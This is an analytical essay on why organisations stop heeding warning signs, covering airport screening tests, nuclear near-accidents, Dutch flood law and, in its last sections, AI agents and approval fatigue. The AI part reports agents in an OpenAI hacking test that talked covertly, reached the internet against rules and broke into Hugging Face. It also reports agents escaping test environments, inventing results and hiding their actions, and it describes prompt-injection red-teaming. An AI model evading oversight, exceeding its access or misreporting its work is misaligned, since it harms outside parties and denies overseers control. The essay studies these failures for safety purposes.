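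### Planting false threats

Airport screeners have no equivalent of a near miss. If a screener overlooks a gun and its owner does nothing with it, nobody finds out. Many countries therefore require software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners who spot one learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly scores fall too low have to retrain.

In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people missing rare targets in visual searches, including making them search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was interrupting the search with short bursts in which half the images contained a target and people were told after each image whether they had been right. They then missed fewer of the rare targets but raised more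 false alarms. In a later study, described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, newly trained airport screeners improved in the same way and remained better after the burst had ended.

Becker and colleagues found that test targets work about as well when they are scattered through the search, as they are at airports. In one of their experiments, people looked for Ts and Os, and one of the two letters made up 80% of the extra targets planted. People found 79% of that letter, compared with 71% when there were no extra targets, but did not get significantly better at finding the other one. The more common letter helped even when searchers got no feedback, which suggests that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common. Suppose an airport puts a false weapon in one bag in 100, and real ones turn up in one bag in 100,000.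 The screener learns from experience to expect a weapon in about 1% of bags, which is far too high an estimate for real weapons but helps the screener stay alert.

Feedback on the real images can make people less willing to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, and this shift was larger in experiments that gave them feedback after every image. Almost all of that feedback confirms that there was no target, so people learn to expect none. The size of the shift may be exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

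A serious limitation of planted targets is that they may only help people find things that resemble them. When Becker and colleagues planted only one of the two letters, people got no better at finding the other. Similarly, planting pictures of known guns and bombs may do little to help airport screeners spot a weapon that looks like none of them. Planted targets are also not always better than the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test images did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people read each scan.

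Governments keep screeners' scores secret, so outsiders can't check how much the software that plants threat images in X-ray scans helps. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that used it detected more threats than airports that did not. But screeners have missed as many as 95% of the items in some covert tests, and American airports already had the software at the time. Some of the failures involved body searches, which the software would not improve.

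### Sagan's challenge

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems can affect each other in ways that nobody foresaw, and trouble spreads too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow thought that such systems need contradictory kinds of management, because people on the spot need freedom to use their judgement when surprises occur, but fast-moving trouble requires strict central control.

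In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. They looked like an easy case for high-reliability theory, because there had been no accidental nuclear war and the military had spent heavily on discipline, training and backups. In the records, Sagan found a long list of near-accidents, many from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

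On the night of 25 October a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also sounded at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it signalled pilots to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway flashing his lights. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida. They had been running a test tape of an attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. A planted threat can therefore be dangerous if the people watching think it is real and have only minutes to respond.

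Backup systems can also cause accidents. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked the radar if it went silent. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost both sources of information at once, as they would have in an attack. Sagan also found that officers had good reasons to play down such incidents, so the organisation learned less from them than it should have.

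Supporters of high-reliability theory have a fairly good answer to Perrow's claim about management. Rochlin and colleagues watched aircraft carrier crews switch between centralised and decentralised management. The ship has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations people of very different ranks argue and correct each other, and senior officers give direct orders only if the crew reaches an impasse. In 1994 La Porte and Rochlin also replied that they had described how some organisations achieve unusual reliability, and had never promised that it would last or that others could copy it.

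Another reply is that the safeguards worked, since all of Sagan's incidents ended without a nuclear explosion. NASA faced the same ambiguity when a backup seal held, which could be taken as evidence of either safety or danger. At Volk Field the last safeguard was a man in a car, and it would be rash to rely on that again. But Perrow's theory also has a weakness. It sets no deadline for the accident it treats as inevitable, so no number of safe years can disprove it.

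Sagan's argument is more convincing about nuclear weapons, while the carrier researchers make a good case about landing jets. But even carriers have some of the faults Sagan describes. Rochlin and colleagues noticed that the Navy hates to admit it is not ready, and that crews do not record a wrong setting if somebody corrects it in time.

### Do these methods need frequent failures?

Carrier crews get a lot of practice, setting the braking machinery 600 to 1,000 times on a busy day, and they find out within seconds whether each landing worked. They also agree on what counts as failure, such as a jet ending up in the sea. The officers who watched for a Soviet attack had neither advantage. No real attack ever came, and the officers could fail in two opposite ways, by missing an attack or by responding to a false alarm. Reducing the risk of one failure tends to increase the risk of the other.

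SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, is the best evidence that an organisation can stay alert without frequent disasters. No submarine certified under it has sunk in more than sixty years. But inspectors still get thousands of pass-or-fail results for every submarine, such as whether a joint holds in a pressure test. This works because engineers know how a submarine sinks, and so which parts to test. The Navy also defined failure narrowly. SUBSAFE covers flooding and the ability to surface, and leaves fires, weapons and reactors to other programmes.

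Organisations therefore need frequent feedback, but it can come from small failures, as long as people know which ones lead to the large one. If they don't, an organisation can collect thousands of reports and pass thousands of inspections without learning much about its greatest danger. A clear but wrong definition of failure can also mislead people. Missile officers at Malmstrom came to see anything short of a perfect test score as failure, and they cheated to get perfect scores.

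## Which laws and funding arrangements outlast public attention?

The laws and funding arrangements that last are those that require a public decision before protection can lapse. A legislature can repeal almost any law an earlier one passed, but ministers find it harder to vote for less safety, or to publish a report admitting it, than to let a budget shrink or masks expire in a warehouse, which requires no vote.

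| Device | What it does | How a later government can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent legal duty | Obliges an agency to do the work until the law changes | Leave the duty unfunded or unenforced |
| Quantified safety standard | Fixes how much risk is acceptable, so outsiders can check | Change the number, or how assessors calculate it |
| Earmarked fund | Reserves money for one purpose | Pay less in, or move money out |
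| Advance appropriation | Provides money now for future years | Cancel what remains, or let it run out |
| Scheduled review | Puts the danger back on the agenda on a fixed date | Lengthen the interval, or ignore the findings |
| Independent monitor | Publishes bad news that a ministry might keep quiet | End its mandate |
| Insurance requirement | Gives an insurer a financial reason to check for danger | Subsidise premiums, or stop checking who has cover |

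Examples of most of these escapes have already come up, such as the closure of the world's pandemic monitoring board this year and Congress's loosening of its bank rules by raising a threshold. Insurance is also limited because insurers care about losses they might have to pay, so they have little reason to worry about a catastrophe that would bankrupt them many times over.

### Dutch flood defence

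On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm surge broke the sea dikes in the south-west of the Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Engineers had warned for years that the dikes were too weak. The government appointed a Delta Commission within three weeks, and the dams and barriers that followed took until 1997 to finish, by which time most Dutch people had been born after the flood.

Work on the Dutch river dikes went less well. It stalled in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because residents objected to losing houses and scenery, and sped up only after high water in 1995 forced about 250,000 people to leave their homes.

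The commission had to decide how high a dike should be, and the mathematician David van Dantzig gave it a method. Suppose that raising a dike by X metres costs kX and cuts the yearly chance of a flood from p₀ to p₀e^(−αX). If a flood would destroy property worth V, and future losses count for less at a rate of δ a year, the building costs and expected losses together come to

kX + p₀e^(−αX)V/δ

This is lowest when the yearly chance of a flood is

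p = kδ/(αV)

If raising a dike by a metre costs €100 million and makes a flood ten times less likely, the discount rate is 4% and the property it protects is worth €10 billion, the optimal chance of a flood is about 1 in 5,800 a year. If the property doubles in value, the optimal chance falls to 1 in 11,500. The formula has no term for how recently the last flood happened, so its result does not change as people forget that flood. For the most heavily populated part of the coast, the commission chose a dike that could withstand a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year.

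Under the present standard, in force since 2017, nobody behind the main defences should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood, according to *Bouwwerk hoogwaterbescherming toelichting bij de platen*, an explanation by ENW, a network of flood-safety experts. If a flood would kill 1% of the people in an area, the yearly chance of a flood there can be at most 1 in 1,000. The law is stricter where many people live or a flood would be especially expensive. It also covers every way a dike can fail, whereas the old standard mainly required dikes to hold back a given water level.

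Checking whether dikes meet a standard of 1 in 10,000 a year requires examining them, because the flood record is too short to use as a test. By the rule of three, 73 years without another disaster like the 1953 flood are compatible with a risk of up to about 4% a year, 400 times the standard.

Dutch law requires the bodies that run the flood defences to assess them at least every twelve years. At the end of 2022, 62% of the 237 stretches that make up about 3,500 km of main defences fell short of the legal standard, and 26% fell so far short that they urgently needed improvement, according to the transport inspectorate's national report, *Landelijk beeld van de staat van de primaire waterkeringen* (Inspectie Leefomgeving en Transport, 2023).

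These figures look worse than they are, because one weak point is enough to fail a whole stretch, which may be many kilometres long, and the standards are set for 2050, when every stretch has to comply. In a letter to parliament on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publications site, the minister attributed the failures partly to stricter standards, more valuable property behind the dikes, new knowledge about their strength and expected climate change. The dikes had not suddenly decayed, but the assessment recorded a shortfall that residents could not have seen for themselves.

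The law sets a probability of flooding, but the inspectorate says that the tools used in the 2022 assessment could not yet calculate one precisely, so assessors sorted stretches of flood defence into five broad categories. More detailed calculations often find that a dike is stronger than people thought.

Two features of the system seem especially worth copying. First, each stretch of dike has a legal lower limit, and most also have a stricter warning value, so managers can start preparing repairs before a dike falls below the legal limit. Second, managers can get money from the national dike-strengthening programme only if the inspectorate confirms that the assessment followed the rules. Finding a weakness is therefore the way to get it fixed, whereas at Thiokol it meant holding up a launch.

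Reviews have become less frequent, though. *Landelijke Rapportage Toetsing 2006* records that an earlier law required a test every five years. The current twelve-year interval may be reasonable for dikes, which change slowly, but it leaves only two more rounds before the 2050 deadline.

### Paying for the dikes

The money comes largely from the Delta Fund, which a law in force since 2012 reserves for flood protection and fresh water. Parliament passed that law even though the Netherlands had had no recent flood disaster, although Hurricane Katrina had worried the government. The law also created the Delta Commissioner, who proposes a programme of work every year and advises the cabinet in public. The national government and the regional water authorities split the cost of dike upgrades equally, according to the Delta Programme's *Delta Plan*. These authorities raise their own taxes and are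 older than the Dutch state, as Envisioning's *The Delta Programme and its fund* points out, so a country without them could not simply copy the arrangement.

The Delta Fund has €2.1 billion for each of 2026 and 2027, according to a budget answer on Officiële bekendmakingen. The Dutch government reached that figure by moving €225 million forward from 2027. It had planned more work than it could pay for because projects usually ran late, but the dike programme caught up and spent all the available money.

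The fund is still too small. *Choosing, sharing and adapting*, the summary of the 2026 Delta Programme, puts the budget for 2015–2050 at about €29 billion and the costs at about €38 billion, give or take €4 billion. One reason for the gap is that the estimated length of dikes needing work rose from 1,500 km in 2014 to 2,000 km in 2023, according to NL Times' *Netherlands needs up to €33 billion to shore up flood defenses* (2023). The government nevertheless told parliament, in another answer on Officiële bekendmakingen, that dike strengthening was on schedule for 2050, with the largest risks addressed first.

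In September 2026 the commissioner, Co Verdaas, said that total Dutch spending on flood defence, fresh water and climate adaptation must at least double from just over €11 billion a year, or about 1% of GDP (DutchNews, *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*, 2026). Two months later he told members of parliament that nobody should have to lobby for the billions that future water works will need (Drimble, *Deltacommissaris laakt lobbyen voor budget grote waterwerken*, 2026), which suggests that people still have to. Verdaas has an interest in a high estimate because his job is to ask for money, but the climate is changing faster than the programme expected, and his word is not the only evidence for the size of the shortfall.

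Earmarking offers less protection than a legal duty. In October 2026 the infrastructure minister moved €567 million, which the government had intended to spend on river and coastal nature from 2033, to the repair of bridges and locks. Eikelboom (2026) reports in *Karremans haalt pot geld leeg voor herstel rivier- en deltanatuur* that the minister still wants to meet European nature law and is working out which projects that requires. The transfer may be right, since old bridges and locks are dangerous too.

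Fresh water has the same commissioner and fund as flood protection, but no equivalent of the legal flood standard. The Delta Programme puts progress towards its 2050 goal at 82% for flood protection and about 10% for fresh water, though the second figure is very uncertain. *Zorgen over zoetwater* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of the freshwater measures the national auditor examined from 2015–2021 fell behind schedule. Deltaprogramma (2026), the programme's latest edition, still lists setting targets for water availability as a task. Flood protection also started half a century earlier, so the legal standard explains only part of the gap, perhaps a small part.

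### Ten years of certainty for biodefence

Project BioShield began in 2004 with $5.6 billion for ten years, to buy drugs and vaccines against weapons such as anthrax and smallpox. A company would develop such a product only if it expected the government to have money to buy it when it was ready. If development took eight years and the budget had a 90% chance of surviving each annual vote, the chance of it surviving all eight would be 0.9^8, or 43%. Appropriating the money in advance removes most of that risk.

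Congress moved part of the ten-year reserve to other work, including research and preparations for pandemic flu. When the ten years ended, Congress authorised another $2.8 billion for 2014–2018 but left the actual amount to each year's budget. The old reserve and the new authorisation both averaged $560 million a year, but Congress provided $255 million in each of the first two years of the new authorisation.

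Funding then recovered, and the $850 million for 2026 buys roughly as much as the old reserve did in an average year. BioShield lost certainty about future funding more than it lost money, because Congress had written an expiry date into the original plan. That uncertainty matters to a company deciding whether to start an eight-year project.

### A deadline without the money

Asteroid detection grew even though no asteroid has caused mass casualties in modern times. In 1994 astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter, and in 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years. It reached 90% by about 2011, and none of those it had found was on course to hit the Earth in the next century. That finding gave people a much better reason to worry less about large asteroids than a century without a disaster did.

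In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, which could destroy a city or a region, by the end of 2020, but it did not provide extra money. NASA replied in 2007 that it could not afford a new programme. Its annual spending on near-Earth objects later rose, from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014 and well over $100 million by the end of the decade. A meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, injuring about 1,500 people, helped the case for more funding.

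By the deadline, astronomers had found only about 40% of an estimated 25,000 objects. They were adding around 500 a year, or 2% of the total, so at that pace they would have needed another 25 years to reach 90%. Meeting the target sooner required a dedicated space telescope, NEO Surveyor. A budget request pushed its launch back by two years, and NASA then committed to launching it by June 2028.

Nobody faced a penalty for missing the date, but the target gave supporters of the telescope a legal obligation to cite and a percentage that anyone could check. Without those, the shortfall would have been much harder to notice.

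### Why some reforms survive

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik compared what happened to American reforms after they became law. He argued that a reform lasts if it breaks up the old arrangement and leads people to organise their lives or businesses around the new one.

Airline deregulation is his clearest example of a reform that lasted. Congress abolished the board that had set fares and routes, so airlines that missed the old system had nobody to lobby for its return. The airlines rebuilt their networks, and new companies entered the market. The 1986 tax reform did much worse. It closed many loopholes, but it left in place the committees that could open new ones and created few groups with a strong reason to defend the simpler system. Congress soon began adding exceptions again.

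Dutch flood defence fits this theory well. Millions of people live and work on land that would flood without it, and each new building gives another owner a reason to want the dikes maintained. Under van Dantzig's formula, the building also justifies a slightly higher dike. A stockpile of masks has no comparable group of supporters, because most people who would need a mask do not know it yet.

Patashnik's cases can't establish how much of a reform's survival comes from these investments, because companies also invest when they already expect a law to last. Most of his cases concern markets, taxes and benefits, where people notice a reversal quickly. Safety rules can also create opponents with large investments, as happened with the banks after 2010.

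### The case against durability

People who depend on a programme will defend it whether or not it is still the best use of the money. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that, for most of the previous decade, nearly half the budget of the US national medical stockpile went on anthrax vaccine from one company, Emergent BioSolutions. The stockpile then ran short of masks, which no company had built a comparable business on supplying, in the covid-19 pandemic. Anthrax was a real danger, but the spending on the vaccine lasted partly because Emergent had built its business on those sales.

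A number fixed in law also goes out of date. The Netherlands used flood standards from the 1960s for about half a century, while its population and wealth grew far beyond what the original calculations assumed. And every binding rule takes a choice away from later voters, who may know more about the danger and have more urgent uses for the money.

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Renewal requires attention, which a safety law is least likely to get during a quiet period. Sunset clauses are still the usual choice. They suit rules written in a hurry, and opponents may accept a temporary rule when they would block a permanent one.

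American rules on protecting chemical plants from terrorists expired in July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend them, but one senator's objection kept the Senate from passing the extension in time. The difficulty of passing legislation normally protects existing laws, but it helped end these rules because they needed an extension to stay in force.

A scheduled review gets most of the benefit of a sunset clause at less risk, because the rule stays in force if nobody acts. The Dutch have changed the flood standard, but dike managers' duties don't lapse if parliament is busy with something else. Bad rules survive in the same way. A sunset clause is therefore the better default when a government could restore the rule quickly after a mistake, and a review is better when the first serious mistake might be irreversible.

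## Have AI companies and users begun to treat warning signs as normal?

Many users have begun to treat warning signs as normal. They let AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, act without first checking what the agents are about to do. The evidence that companies have done the same is less complete, because outsiders know what happened before the most serious incident of 2026 but not why staff let it continue.

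### Rehberger's argument

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in December 2025. An agent can misunderstand its instructions, or obey hostile ones that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email (prompt injection). Companies let agents take consequential actions anyway. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they lower their guard or stop having people check the agents' actions, reasoning that "it worked last time" (Rehberger, quoted in Willison, 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*). Rehberger thinks these companies are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security.

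His argument meets some of the conditions for normalization of deviance better than others. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all acknowledge the danger, according to daily.dev's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a summary of the essay. It is less clear that they have departed from a standard of their own. Security engineers have long treated outside input as untrusted, but a company that started using agents last year may never have had a rule for them. The summary also blames competitive pressure. A company that takes a known risk to keep up with its rivals may not have been reassured by a year without incidents, and Rasmussen's account of drift under pressure may fit it better.

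Companies can get better evidence of safety by attacking their own products than by going a year without incidents. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections, ten times each, on agents while an automated system checked their actions. None of the 720 attempts worked against three of Anthropic's Claude models, while 5.83% worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

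None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they were ten tries at each of 72 attacks, and tries at the same attack are not independent. If only the 72 different attacks are counted, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 4%, compared with about 0.4% for 720 independent attempts. Trajectory Labs had also refined the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a real attacker would refine them against the current one.

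### Before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. The test measured hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do without them. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or communicate with each other.

OpenAI published a technical report in August that dates the warning signs:

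- In May, during training, agents began leaving messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. By 26 May some had also found a way onto the internet. Around that time an internal team noticed an agent using this message board, and noticed internet access that OpenAI did not allow.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
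- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package store. Responders found the next day that somebody had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.
- On 8 July agents got back onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The break-in began about six and a half weeks after the internal team's observation and two weeks after the alert. OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI made the connection three days later. It conceded in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in *The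 Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it wrote that they "should have".

Other companies besides OpenAI also had warning signs. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped from test environments, invented results or tried to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR models and confidential information for the study, so they had good reason to expect more incidents.

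We can't tell from the count whether such behaviour was becoming more common, because we don't know how many tasks the agents had attempted. Keeping a record is also a good sign. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company logs its agents' misbehaviour, such as an attempt to change a live database, and used such examples to tune its automated check. But NASA recorded its burnt seals too, so a record is useful only if it leads to a repair.

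Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that developers had long expected such an incident and that this was an "open secret" among them (Toner, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*). If so, OpenAI can't easily claim it was surprised. But people can expect an accident without having decided to tolerate its causes, and Toner adds that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent one.

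### Why did nobody stop it?

The decision on 27 June is the best evidence that OpenAI's staff had begun to accept deviance. The responders knew that agents were using a message board nobody had given them, but the test continued. This may have been easier to excuse because agents in a hacking test are supposed to break into things. NASA's "in-family" label similarly made foam strikes look familiar.

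Zvi Mowshowitz's *What Happened* criticises OpenAI's actions in July on similar grounds. The company rebuilt the package store and fixed the particular flaw, but it kept training models that had already learned from using the message board. NASA similarly repaired the space shuttle's tiles in 1983 but did not fix the foam.

However, the leaders who dealt with the July crash did not know about the message board. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point", WIRED reported. They could not have come to accept something they had never heard of, so the decision to resume testing looks more like a failure to pass on information. The same may be true of May, unless the team that noticed the agents reported it and somebody decided it was unimportant.

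OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, and used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It later calculated that the system it had by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It was sensible to switch off the safeguards that stop a model from hacking, because they would have hidden what the model could do, but monitoring could have run without affecting the result.

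Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that security specialists have mostly blamed this kind of negligence, while AI safety researchers have mostly blamed the models' goals. They lean towards the specialists' view. They think known methods would have prevented this incident, although controlling more capable agents will take new research. They are well-known sceptics of AI catastrophe, and they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Their view is compatible with Toner's, because a company without a general solution can still fail to use partial ones.

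The lack of this protection doesn't count as normalization of deviance, because it never covered these tests and so could not have eroded. But OpenAI did have a standard that these agents should stay off the internet, and some staff knew by late May that agents were breaking it.

I would expect to find different things in OpenAI's internal records depending on which explanation is right:

| Explanation | What the records would contain |
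|---|---|
| Staff had come to accept the behaviour | Similar alerts that responders had closed without action, and a note from 27 June reasoning that earlier cases had done no harm |
| Information did not reach the right people | A report from May that went no further than one team, or no report at all |
| Nobody had built the protection | Test plans that never mention monitoring, and no request for it |

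A request for monitoring that managers refused because earlier tests had gone well would point back to accepted deviance.

No outsider has published an answer. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, but they concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that companies keep detailed logs of their agents' actions so that investigators can work out why an incident happened. They also point out that aviation investigators look beyond the immediate error to supervision and the organisation. For OpenAI, that would mean examining what the staff knew and decided as carefully as what the agents did.

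I suspect that poor communication and missing protections explain more of this than accepted deviance does. NASA had more than four years between the first burnt seal and the loss of *Challenger*, and was reassured each time a flight landed safely. OpenAI's staff had less than seven weeks between the internal team's observation and the break-in, and they did respond to the crash. The exception is 27 June, when the responders already had the information, whereas better reporting might have helped in May and July. On 27 June they needed a rule that made them stop the test unless they could show it was safe. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule for its most severe alerts.

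### Approving without looking

Psychologists call the tendency to check an automated system too little "automation complacency." *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when other tasks compete for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. A programmer who uses an agent is in this position, because the agent keeps interrupting other work to ask permission.

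Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. This rate alone is weak evidence of complacency, because most requests are harmless. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

Anthropic therefore ran a better test. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

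These results resemble the experiments on radar operators and baggage screeners, where people missed more as time passed or when targets were rare. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own code, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing human approval with its automated check. Even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would still miss more than half of them.

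Independent studies have found a similar pattern. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without checking it closely. Reviewing the code is not enough, because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions without close checks more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents, but knowing about the danger evidently doesn't make people check.

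People without a software background do no better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested 113 of them in a simulated day in which an agent tried to do things its user had not asked for. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that participants explicitly approved most of the unwanted actions that went through. Letting people write their own rules in advance blocked fewer of these actions than asking them about each one.

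Permission requests from AI agents can be too frequent or too uninformative for users to review them well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving AI agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so even a careful reader might have approved it.

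In their responses to a US government consultation, Anthropic and Perplexity both described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### When is it reasonable not to check?

Approving commands without reading them is sometimes sensible. Suppose that one command in 5,000 would do damage that takes ten hours to repair. Approving a command unread then adds an average of 7.2 seconds of repair time, which is less than the ten seconds it might take to read it. If the damage would take 100 hours to repair, the average rises to 72 seconds, and reading is well worth the time. It is therefore complacent to read a command that could destroy a company's database no more carefully than one that edits a draft.

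Experienced users may also be changing how they supervise. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users do so in more than 40% after 750 sessions. But the experienced users interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, according to Blockchain News. Anthropic's study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that users come to trust the tool gradually, though some may just be changing a default setting they never liked. Watching the work and stepping in could be better than approving every command, provided the user steps in before the tool does irreversible damage.

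In August 2026 Anthropic began to make its automated check the default for many customers. Anthropic had tested the check before dropping the old safeguard, so this was not normalization of deviance. In testing, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Human reviewers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the check missed 17%, or about nine. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

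People are better at reviewing larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Asking users less often, about more important things, is probably a better use of their attention. But Claude Code goes back to asking about individual actions if the automated check blocks three in a row. Careful reading matters most at that point, and the user may not have read a command for weeks.

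## Do advancing AI capabilities keep the danger in view, or do people get used to it?

Americans have not become less worried about AI as it has improved enormously and many more people have begun using it. Since 2023, about half have said they are more concerned than excited about it. But very few voters treat AI as a leading issue, and government interest in its dangers has fallen and risen again over the same period.

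### How people could get used to it

Habituation means responding less to something that is repeated or grows slowly. Each new AI model is only somewhat better than the last, so there may never be a moment that startles people. Daily use also makes AI seem ordinary. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, people may trust the next warning less, even if the evidence for it is better.

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues measured how quickly people adjust to gradual changes in temperature. They searched 2.18 billion American tweets from 2014 to 2016 for comments about the weather, and compared each county's temperature in a given week with its average for that week in 1981–1990. Some counties had warmed much more than others since then, so the researchers could test whether people stopped remarking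 on unusual temperatures after several years of them.

Moore and colleagues found that people got used to unusual temperatures. People tweeted about the weather more when it was unusually cold for the place and season, but not if the same weeks had been that cold for more than five years running. Interest in unusual heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less certain. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier. Extreme temperatures still made their tweets about other subjects gloomier, and the researchers found no sign that this effect wore off, even after five to ten years.

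A moving baseline doesn't make a growing danger invisible. Suppose that something increases by g a year, and that people compare its present level, x(t), with its average level from two to eight years ago. The middle of that period is five years back, so the difference they notice is

x(t) − average of x(t − 2), …, x(t − 8) = 5g

The difference stays the same however large x becomes. If people judged AI this way, steady progress would keep concern steady and faster progress would increase it. If progress stopped, the difference would fall to zero within eight years, even if dangerous systems were still in use.

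For weather, the difference between actual and expected temperatures is small. Moore and colleagues projected American temperatures for this century under a high-emissions scenario and found that about a quarter of years would still seem cooler than expected. The study is only a rough guide to AI, because AI has no standard measure comparable to temperature and because tweets about cold weather don't directly measure worry about the climate.

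### Why new abilities could be reminders

Decades can pass without a flood to remind people why flood defences exist. AI, by contrast, has stayed in the news because of new abilities, threats to jobs and incidents.

A striking event may do little to change what people believe about the underlying danger. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* analysed 1,605 survey responses about the weather in 2022. People who had experienced more record-breaking hot days were more likely to say that the year's heat was worse than in previous years, but each extra day moved the average answer by less than a hundredth of a point on a five-point scale. Record days had no detectable effect on belief in climate change.

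### How governments lost interest and regained it

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, governments including those of the United States and China met at Bletchley Park in England and acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. A US executive order issued that autumn required leading developers to share safety test results with the government.

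The AI summit in Paris in February 2025 was mostly about investment and adoption. J. D. Vance, the US vice president, told the audience he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. His government had already rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

This change took only fifteen months, so forgetting is a poor explanation for it. A new administration had taken office wanting less regulation, much as it wanted less spending on pandemic preparedness.

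American policy began to reverse in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed national security officials and financial regulators. In June, President Trump invited AI companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, but his order ruled out compulsory licensing. The same week, after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos, the government put both models under export controls. It lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards.

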